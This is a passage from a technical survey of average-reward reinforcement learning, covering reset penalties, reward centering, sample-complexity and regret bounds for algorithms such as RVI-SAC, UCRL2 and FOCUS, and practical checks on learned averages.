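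RVI-SAC estimates G using the mean Q over a batch, adjusted for the bonus, as its reference function. Because this mean is noisy, G moves only 0.5% of the way towards it at each update. On the Ant task, performance was much worse without this smoothing. Hisaki and Ono also tried replacing the mean with the value of a single state–action pair, and two of the three pairs they tested gave worse results.

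ASAC sets G to the average reward and bonus in its batches, which include data from older, usually worse policies, so G can be too low. ASAC also subtracts Q(0, 0), the value of the all-zero state and action, from the critic's estimate for the next step. Adamczyk and colleagues introduce this subtraction to fix the additive constant in Q, but it also compensates for errors in G. If the values are exact for the current policy, G + Q(0, 0) equals the true gain, so when G is too low by 0.1, Q(0, 0) settles at 0.1.

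### Falls and resets

Simulated walking tasks usually end when the robot falls. If the reward is 0 forever after a fall, every policy that eventually falls has a gain of 0. The usual remedy is to return the robot to the start after each fall and subtract a reset cost from the reward. The gain is then the average reward per step minus the reset cost times the average number of falls per step.

The reset penalty is part of the objective, so changing it can change the policy ordering. Suppose one robot gets a reward of 5 per step and falls every 100 steps, while another gets 4.5 and never falls. With a penalty of 10 per reset, the first robot has a gain of 4.9 and ranks higher. With a penalty of 100, its gain is 4 and it ranks lower.

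ATRPO uses a fixed penalty of 100 for each fall. When Hisaki and Ono compared fixed penalties of 0, 10, 100, 250 and 500 on Ant, 10 worked best. With RVI-SAC, the designer instead chooses a target frequency of falls, by default one per 1,000 steps. A second critic estimates how often the robot falls, and the penalty rises while the estimate is above the target. The target means the same thing whatever the scale of the rewards.

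ASAC sets the penalty for falling to about ten times the recent average reward. The penalty adapts to the scale of the rewards, but it also changes if a constant is added to every reward. If rewards average −1, the penalty is about −10, so the agent earns a bonus for falling. The sign of the average reward is therefore worth checking before using this rule.

Wan and colleagues trained discounted methods on continuing versions of these tasks with two reset costs. The methods included three off-policy actor-critics (SAC, DDPG and TD3) and PPO, a successor to TRPO. The following results are for 10,000 steps after training, and the rewards exclude the reset cost.

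| Method and task | Reward per step, cost 1 | Reward per step, cost 100 | Resets, cost 1 | Resets, cost 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, Humanoid | 6.21 | 7.78 | 275 | 6 |
| SAC, Humanoid | 7.64 | 7.61 | 215 | 2 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 7.66 | 6.28 | 202 | 112 |
| DDPG, Ant | 7.13 | 4.60 | 21 | 29 |

A higher cost increased TD3's reward, even before the cost was subtracted, so it made the task easier to learn as well as changing the objective. The higher cost had the opposite effect on DDPG in Ant. Reporting the reward and the number of falls separately shows the trade-off each policy makes.

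Letting the agent decide when to reset avoids a fixed reset rule but makes learning harder. On Humanoid, all four methods did considerably worse when the agent chose its resets. DDPG earned a reward of 4.10 per step, while a random policy with the usual resets earned about 4.6.

Resets also keep the agent in a familiar part of the state space. In Swimmer without resets, the snake-like robot kept turning in one direction until the angle of its front segment reached −50 radians, so the network kept receiving inputs unlike any it had seen. Wan and colleagues converted all angles to the range from −π to π, which doesn't change the physics. The lead over a random policy grew more than fourfold for TD3 and more than tenfold for DDPG and SAC. Inputs that can grow without limit are therefore worth checking for before blaming the objective.

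### Scores against tuned discounting

Hisaki and Ono compared RVI-SAC with SAC at γ = 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999 on six MuJoCo tasks, with ten runs each. SAC needed γ = 0.999 on Swimmer and did best with 0.99 on the others. RVI-SAC matched or beat the best SAC setting on every task except HalfCheetah. This is a reasonably fair test of the discount factor, since SAC could use a different γ for each task.

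However, RVI-SAC had its automatic reset cost and SAC did not. In a second comparison, SAC received the same reset cost on the four tasks with falls, and RVI-SAC still did better. That comparison ran SAC only with γ = 0.99, which had been its best value on those tasks in the first. The two comparisons are good evidence that the average-reward version can match tuned discounting on these tasks without a search over γ.

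The evidence that ASAC outperforms discounted methods is weaker. Adamczyk and colleagues mainly compare it with older average-reward methods. Over 20 runs per task, ASAC learned fastest and reached the highest scores. An appendix shows it ahead of SAC on the tasks tested, but they show a search over γ only for Swimmer, where SAC performed poorly at the default of 0.99 and solved the task after tuning. They did not compare ASAC with RVI-SAC, so it is unclear which is better.

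### Subtracting the average inside a discounted method

Reward centering modifies a discounted method by subtracting the estimated average reward from every reward. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) justify this in *Reward Centering* with the expansion of the discounted value given earlier. The first term, J/(1 − γ), is the same for every state in a unichain environment, so it does not help the agent choose an action.

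For "hold in 0, flip in 1" at γ = 0.99, the discounted values are 80.2 and 79.2. A network with an error of 1% can be wrong by 0.8, almost as much as the difference between the states. Subtracting the average of 0.8 from each reward changes the values to 0.2 and −0.8. At γ = 0.999, the original values are 800.2 and 799.2, but the values after subtraction are still 0.2 and −0.8.

The simplest estimate of the average is a running mean of the rewards. It measures the gain of the policy that collects the data, which may differ from the policy the agent is evaluating. In one test by Naik and colleagues, the evaluated policy had a gain of 0.25, but the running mean settled near 0.5. An error of 0.25 shifts every discounted value by 0.25/(1 − γ), or 25 at γ = 0.99.

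Their second method updates the average and the values as Differential Q-learning does, but with a discounted error:

δ = r − G + γ · V(s′) − V(s).

This removes most of the constant. In the switch with η = 1 and γ = 0.99, G settles at 0.793 instead of 0.8, and the values settle at about 0.90 and −0.10.

Naik and colleagues tested Q-learning on the queuing task with ten servers, with 50 runs per setting. As γ rose from 0.5 to 0.999, the typical size of the learned values rose from 4.8 to 1,434 without centering, and from 0.17 to 0.51 with it. Q-learning without centering did worse when γ was close to 1, but with centering, performance kept improving up to γ = 1 for a wide range of η. The comparison is fair because both versions used the same range of discount factors with tuned step sizes, and the task has no resets.

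On larger tasks, centering reduces the harm from a high γ but doesn't remove it. Wan and colleagues raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999 on Humanoid with the usual resets. The four methods lost 42% to 75% of their lead over a random policy without centering, and 3% to 13% with it. But on a version of Ant without resets, TD3 lost 66% of its lead and SAC lost 41% even with centering, so designers still need to tune γ on difficult tasks.

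Centering also protects learning from a constant offset in the rewards, which does not affect the limit-average ordering. When Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward on Humanoid, DDPG, TD3 and SAC did worse than a random policy. With centering, none of the three lost more than 8% of its lead.

Their overall scores are less fair to ordinary discounting because they use the best setting for each method, and in most tasks the centered versions had 15 settings while the ordinary versions had two. The average is also misleading. Centering improved SAC by 158% on average over 15 MuJoCo tasks, but the median improvement was 3%, and most of the average came from a 2,273% improvement on Swimmer.

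Centering is unsuitable for episodic tasks. If an agent in a maze gets −1 per step until it reaches the exit, subtracting the average makes every reward 0, and the agent no longer has a reason to leave.

### Step sizes and evaluation length

The gain estimate G should change slowly enough to smooth out noise but quickly enough to follow an improving policy. In RVI-SAC, a step size of 0.005 halves an error in G in about 139 updates. ASAC also uses 0.005, but as a learning rate for Adam, an optimiser that moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so G needs about 1,000 updates to rise from 0 to 5 and about 100,000 to reach 500. With large rewards, the designer should therefore raise this rate or rescale the rewards. For reward centering, Wan and colleagues tried step sizes from 0.0003 to 0.03.

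An evaluation has to be long enough that early rewards barely affect the average. Suppose a robot eventually earns 5 per step but falls a total of 250 short of that rate while it gets up to speed. Its average is 4.75 over 1,000 steps and 4.975 over 10,000, so the shorter test could rank it below a robot that earns 4.9 per step from the start.

Tests also need to be long when falls are rare. If a robot falls at random an average of once per 1,000 steps, which is RVI-SAC's target, it has a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-step test without falling. Hisaki and Ono use tests of at most 1,000 steps that end at the first fall. Wan and colleagues come closer to measuring a limit average by running each final policy for 10,000 steps and continuing after resets.

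### An application to pricing

Frick used average-reward soft actor-critic in 2026 to study whether pricing programs can learn to collude. Two simulated firms with identical costs repeatedly set prices, and each firm's program observes only the market prices and its own profit. Frick chose the average-reward objective to avoid picking a discount factor for very short pricing periods.

The programs could settle on high prices within about 50,000 periods, compared with about a million in earlier work with Q-learning. If prices change every hour, that is nearly six years instead of more than a century. In 36% of the tests, the programs had learned to punish price cuts severely enough that a one-period cut was unprofitable. In the other tests, the profit from a cut was typically hundredths of a percent.

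The experiment does not show how much of the speed-up comes from the limit average, because Frick's programs also used neural networks, continuous prices and a different exploration method. Each firm's environment also changes as its rival learns, so convergence proofs for a single agent do not apply.

A one-period price cut with temporary effects also leaves the limit average unchanged. Judging whether the cut is profitable requires comparing total profits, as bias does. Frick treats the strategy with the highest average profit as the bias-optimal one, but a strategy can have the highest average without being bias-optimal.

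## How much experience learning takes

Some of the learning algorithms described so far eventually find an optimal policy, but a designer also needs to know how long that takes. For discounted sums, some algorithms have a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. The designer chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples it needs depends only on ε, δ, γ and the numbers of states and actions. No algorithm can have such a guarantee for limit averages in every environment.

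### A rare event that decides the long run

Suppose a plant has two pumps. The agent starts with pump 1 and can switch permanently to pump 2. It earns 1 per step while its pump runs and 0 forever once the pump breaks. One pump never breaks, and the other breaks with a tiny probability p at each step. The agent does not know which is which.

As long as nothing breaks, a policy stays with pump 1 forever with some probability x. Its gain is x if pump 1 is the sound one and at most 1 − x if pump 1 is flawed, so no policy has a gain above 1/2 in both cases. To do better, the learner has to see a pump break. If p is one in a million and the learner tests each pump 10,000 times, there is a 99% chance that neither breaks. More tests would help with this value of p, but for any fixed number of tests, a small enough p makes it unlikely that either pump breaks.

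Alur and colleagues used a pair of environments like this to prove that no PAC algorithm exists for safety goals such as "the pump never breaks". In the pump example, a policy's gain equals its probability of meeting that goal, so the argument also applies to limit averages. Discounted sums avoid the problem because such a rare event barely changes them. At γ = 0.99, always using the sound pump is worth 100 and always using the flawed one is worth 99.99, so either choice is nearly optimal.

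Yang determined which LTL goals have a PAC algorithm. They are the finitary goals, whose truth depends only on a fixed number of initial steps. "Reach the flag within 15 steps" is finitary, but "eventually reach the flag" and "always stay out of the water" are not. For every goal that is not finitary, Yang constructs two environments that differ only in what happens after a transition of probability p. A learner that is allowed to fail with probability δ needs at least

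ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

samples to do well in both. For δ = 0.1 and p = one in a million, that is about 1.6 million samples, and the number grows without limit as p shrinks. The proof lets the learner sample any transition it likes, so access to a simulator does not remove the obstacle.

Yang lists several ways around this result. The designer can put a deadline on the goal, accept an error estimate that may be uselessly wide, or assume more about the environment. Most of the theory of limit averages takes the last approach and lets the number of samples depend on how slowly things happen in the environment.

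### Measures of a slow environment

Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, compare four such measures:

- **Diameter (D):** the expected number of steps to travel between two states by the fastest policy, for the worst pair of states.
- **Uniform mixing time:** the number of steps until the agent's location no longer depends much on where it started, for the slowest deterministic policy.
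- **Span of the optimal bias (H):** the gap between the highest and lowest bias under a Blackwell-optimal policy.
- **Transient time (B):** the expected number of steps before the agent enters a recurrent class, for the worst deterministic policy and starting state.

In the two-state switch, the fastest way to change state is to flip, which takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 steps on average, so D = 1.25. The best policy has a bias span of 1, as noted earlier, so H = 1. Every policy keeps visiting both states, so B = 0.

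If rewards lie between 0 and 1, H is at most D, because an agent in a bad state can reach a good one in at most D steps on average and loses at most 1 in reward per step on the way. H is also at most eight times the mixing time. The mixing time is infinite if some policy makes the agent alternate between two states forever, even when H is small. A guarantee in terms of H is therefore stronger than one in terms of D or the mixing time.

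In multichain environments, however, H can fail to reflect the difficulty at all. In an example from Zurek and Chen, the agent can take a safe job that pays 0.5 per step forever, or stay in a risky job that pays 1 per step but has a 1 in 10,000 chance per step of ruin, after which the reward is always 0. The best policy takes the safe job immediately. Under this policy, the reward at each step from any starting state equals that state's gain, so all the biases are 0.

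| Measure | Two-state switch | Safe or risky job |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter D | 1.25 | Infinite |
| Uniform mixing time | 2 | Undefined |
| Span H | 1 | 0 |
| Transient time B | 0 | 10,000 |

A learner that samples the risky job 1,000 times has a 90% chance of never seeing ruin, in which case the risky job looks twice as good as the safe one. Unlike H, B reflects this danger.

### Sampling from a simulator

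Suppose a simulator can produce the next state for any state and action. For weakly communicating environments with S states and A actions, Zurek and Chen proved in 2024 that the total number of samples needed is, apart from logarithmic factors,

S · A · H / ε².

Their method solves a discounted problem instead:

1. Sample every state–action pair equally often, and use the observed shares as estimates of the transition probabilities.
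2. Set γ = 1 − ε/(12H).
3. Add a tiny random amount to each reward to break ties, and find the best discounted policy in the estimated environment.

This γ works because a state's discounted value, multiplied by 1 − γ, is roughly the gain plus (1 − γ) times the bias. The bias varies by at most H, so this γ keeps the distortion to about ε/12. For the switch and ε = 0.12, the formula gives γ = 0.99. The best policy's discounted values are then 80.2 and 79.2, which become 0.802 and 0.792 when multiplied by 1 − γ, both within 0.01 of the gain of 0.8. Because the designer accepts an error of ε, γ can be much lower than the Blackwell discount factor, which guarantees an exact optimum.

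In multichain environments, B + H replaces H in both the sample count and the formula for γ. The two-job example shows why γ must depend on B. Even an agent that knows all the probabilities prefers the risky job unless γ exceeds 10,000/10,001.

In *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, Zurek and Chen later removed the remaining logarithmic gaps, so that the upper and lower bounds now differ only by a constant factor. The lower bound applies to learners that decide in advance how often to sample each pair. They also showed that discounting is unnecessary in communicating environments. The learner can directly compute a deterministic bias-optimal policy for the estimated environment. With n samples per pair, its gain is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

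54 · √( D · ln(24S³A/δ) / n )

of the best.

For the switch, with an error of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 3.3 million samples of each pair. But 20 samples of each are enough to identify the best policy with a probability above 99.9%, because flipping and holding behave so differently. The formula's figure is much higher because it has to cover the hardest environment with the same diameter, and because Zurek and Chen did not try to make the constants small. The formula is therefore less useful for planning a sample size than for showing how the number of samples grows. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and doubling the diameter takes twice as many.

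The direct method can be run without knowing D. The discounted method requires an upper bound on H, which cannot be reliably obtained from data alone. For any T, Zurek and Chen (2024) construct two four-state environments, with spans of 1 and T, that cannot be reliably told apart with a given number of samples. Learning a good policy can still be possible when the span cannot be estimated. These two environments, for example, have only one action, so every policy is optimal. In later work, Zurek and Chen try several values of γ and choose between them with a statistical test, which gives almost the same rate without knowing H.

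### Q-learning and shared learning

The methods above store an estimate of every transition probability. Q-learning stores only a table of values, but until recently its guarantees were much weaker. *Achieving ε⁻² Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that two 2024 bounds on the number of samples needed in unichain environments grew as ε⁻⁹ and ε⁻⁶, where ε is the error. At those rates, halving the error would take 512 or 64 times as many samples.

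Their own algorithm, lazy Q-learning, needs only four times as many. It acts as if the agent stays in its current state with probability 1/2 at every step, whatever action the agent takes. This removes periodic behaviour, much like the partial steps in relative value iteration, and leaves the best actions and the highest gain unchanged. The guarantee requires a reference state that the agent can reach from every state under every deterministic policy. It holds both with a simulator and for an agent that learns from a single run.

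The ε⁻² rate accounts only for ε and, with a simulator, the numbers of states and actions. It treats everything else as constant, and these constants may be enormous. The proof uses a specially constructed measure of error and shows that each update shrinks it. If the slowest policy takes ten steps on average to reach the reference state, each update is guaranteed to shrink the error by only about 0.0009%. The result shows how the experience needed grows as the target error falls, but not that lazy Q-learning is fast on a particular task.

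In *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*, Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026) assume only that the environment is weakly communicating. They run ordinary discounted Q-learning with a simulator and change γ and the step size on a schedule. Estimating the highest gain takes about S·A·H³/ε³ samples. Finding a policy whose gain is within ε of the highest takes about S·A·H⁵/ε⁵, so a learner can have a good estimate of the highest gain long before it has a good policy.

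They also study federated learning, in which several agents learn separately and a central server periodically combines their value tables. With M agents, each needs 1/M as many samples. Estimating the gain (the long-run average reward) takes about H/ε rounds of communication, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of agents. For H = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 100 rounds.

### When the real environment differs from the simulator

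A simulator's transition probabilities are rarely exact, so Yang and colleagues let an adversary shift up to a fraction σ of each action's outcome probability to other states. They judge a policy by its lowest gain under any such change, and they assume that the environment remains unichain whatever the adversary does.

With σ = 0.05 in the switch, the adversary can raise the chance of leaving state 0 under "hold" from 0.2 to 0.25 and lower the chance of leaving state 1 under "flip" from 0.8 to 0.75. The best policy's gain then falls from 0.8 to 0.75. Yang and colleagues prove that the best worst-case gain is at most σH₀ below the ordinary optimum, where H₀ is the span without the adversary. In the switch, H₀ = 1, so the loss of 0.05 equals the bound.

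If the target error ε is well above σH₀, the designer can ignore the adversary and solve the ordinary problem. Below that level, learning can cost more. Let Hσ be the span of the optimal bias when the adversary is present. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed is S·A/ε² times

- min(H₀, Hσ) if ε is above σH₀
- min(H₀, Hσ) + σHσ² if ε is below σH₀.

With σ = 0.01 and both spans equal to 20, the factor rises from 20 to 24. If Hσ is 200 instead, it rises to 420. Either span can be much larger than the other, so an environment that takes little experience to learn exactly can take a lot to learn robustly. Yang and colleagues give one method for known spans and another whose settings come from the data, and both achieve these rates.

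### Learning while acting

When an agent learns without a simulator, its mistakes reduce the reward it collects. Its regret after T steps is T times the highest gain, minus the reward it has collected. If regret grows more slowly than T, the agent's average reward approaches the highest gain. An agent in a general multichain environment can get trapped in a low-gain region, so regret bounds usually assume a communicating or weakly communicating environment.

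Auer and colleagues proved the first well-known bound in 2008 for their algorithm UCRL2. UCRL2 keeps a range of plausible transition probabilities for each action and follows the policy that would be best if the most favourable ones were true. The agent then either does well or collects data that narrow the ranges. UCRL2's regret grows at most as D·S·√(AT), and no algorithm can guarantee less than about √(DSAT).

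EBF, which Zhang and Ji published in 2019, achieves the best possible regret rate of √(HSAT), but it must be given the span H in advance, and no efficient way to run it is known. Several researchers had conjectured that any algorithm with a regret bound based on H would need to be given H. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) disproved this with PMEVI-DT, which reaches the same rate efficiently without being given H.

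The best current bounds are for FOCUS, an algorithm from Zamir, Zurek and Chen's *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026). FOCUS estimates the transition probabilities, adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, and solves a discounted problem with γ = 1 − 1/T. It also caps the gap between the highest and lowest state values. It solves the problem again whenever the number of times it has tried some action in some state doubles.

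The last column of the table gives the number of steps before each algorithm's guarantee reaches the optimal rate. It uses the formulas that Zamir and colleagues list, without constants or logarithmic factors, for an environment with ten states, four actions and a span of 5.

| Algorithm | Growth of regret | Needs the span? | Reasonable running time? | Steps before the optimal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
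| UCRL2 | D·S·√(AT) | No | Yes | Never |
| EBF | √(HSAT) | Yes | No | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| PMEVI-DT | √(HSAT) | No | Yes | 10⁵⁹ |
| FOCUS, span known | √(HSAT) | Yes | Yes | 20,000 |
| FOCUS, span unknown | √(HSAT) | No | Yes | 100,000 |

After a million steps in this environment, √(HSAT) is about 14,000, or 0.014 per step. If the diameter is 20, the UCRL2 formula gives 0.4 per step. These are worst-case guarantees, so an algorithm may do well long before its guarantee applies.

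If the span H is unknown, FOCUS caps the gap in values at √(T/(S³A)), which is about 16 in this example after a million steps. The guarantee applies once the cap exceeds the true span. Regret bounds also contain a second term that matters mainly in short runs. Zamir and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep this term below about H²SA in every environment without knowing H. FOCUS achieves HS²A if it knows H. For a span of 100 in the same environment, these values are 400,000 and 40,000, respectively.

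FOCUS also does better when the environment is predictable. If every transition is deterministic and the span is known, its regret stays near H·S·A (200 in the example), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the span is unknown, Zamir and colleagues suggest using a limited number of early steps to estimate the diameter and taking that estimate as the cap.

Knowing a bound on the span matters in simpler problems too. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) studies an agent that chooses among options, each with its own hidden state. If the agent knows a bound on the options' bias spans, its regret on any fixed problem can grow as slowly as log T. Without that knowledge, the regret of any algorithm that does well on all such problems must grow faster than log T.

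For environments with irreversible moves, some papers use γ-regret, which compares each reward with 1 − γ times the best discounted value from the agent's current state. FOCUS has a γ-regret guarantee that requires no assumption about recurrent classes. But if a robot slides into a bad valley it cannot leave, γ-regret from then on compares its rewards only with the best it can do in that valley. A low γ-regret therefore does not show that the agent made the right irreversible choice.

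### Checks before trusting a learned average

The most important check is for rare events that cannot be undone. If a fixed policy runs for n steps without a failure, and every step has the same failure probability, that probability could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. A robot that walks 30,000 steps without breaking could still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking at each step. The designer needs a failure-free test about 60 times as long as a system's working life to show with 95% confidence that its chance of failing during that life is below 5%. Where such a test is impossible, the evidence has to come from the system's design, such as a physical barrier at the top of a slope.

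The designer can also compute the bias span of the learned policy from the estimated transition probabilities. In a test of N steps, early rewards can move the expected average away from the gain by at most the span divided by N, which is 0.005 for a span of 50 and 10,000 steps. If the agent learned with a discounted objective, (1 − γ) times the span should be well below the acceptable error. The estimated span can be far too low if the data lack a rare transition, so a small estimate is weaker evidence than a large one.

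The test's random variation has to be estimated carefully because successive rewards are not independent. Under "hold in both", the switch tends to stay in its current state, so the standard error of the average reward over 10,000 steps is 0.01, twice the 0.005 given by a formula for independent rewards. Splitting the run into blocks much longer than the mixing time and comparing the block averages gives a more accurate estimate.

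Finally, the designer can change the estimated probabilities slightly, adding small probabilities for transitions that are physically possible but absent from the data, and recompute the gain. For the sound pump, adding a one-in-a-million chance of permanent breakdown at each step lowers the gain from 1 to 0.
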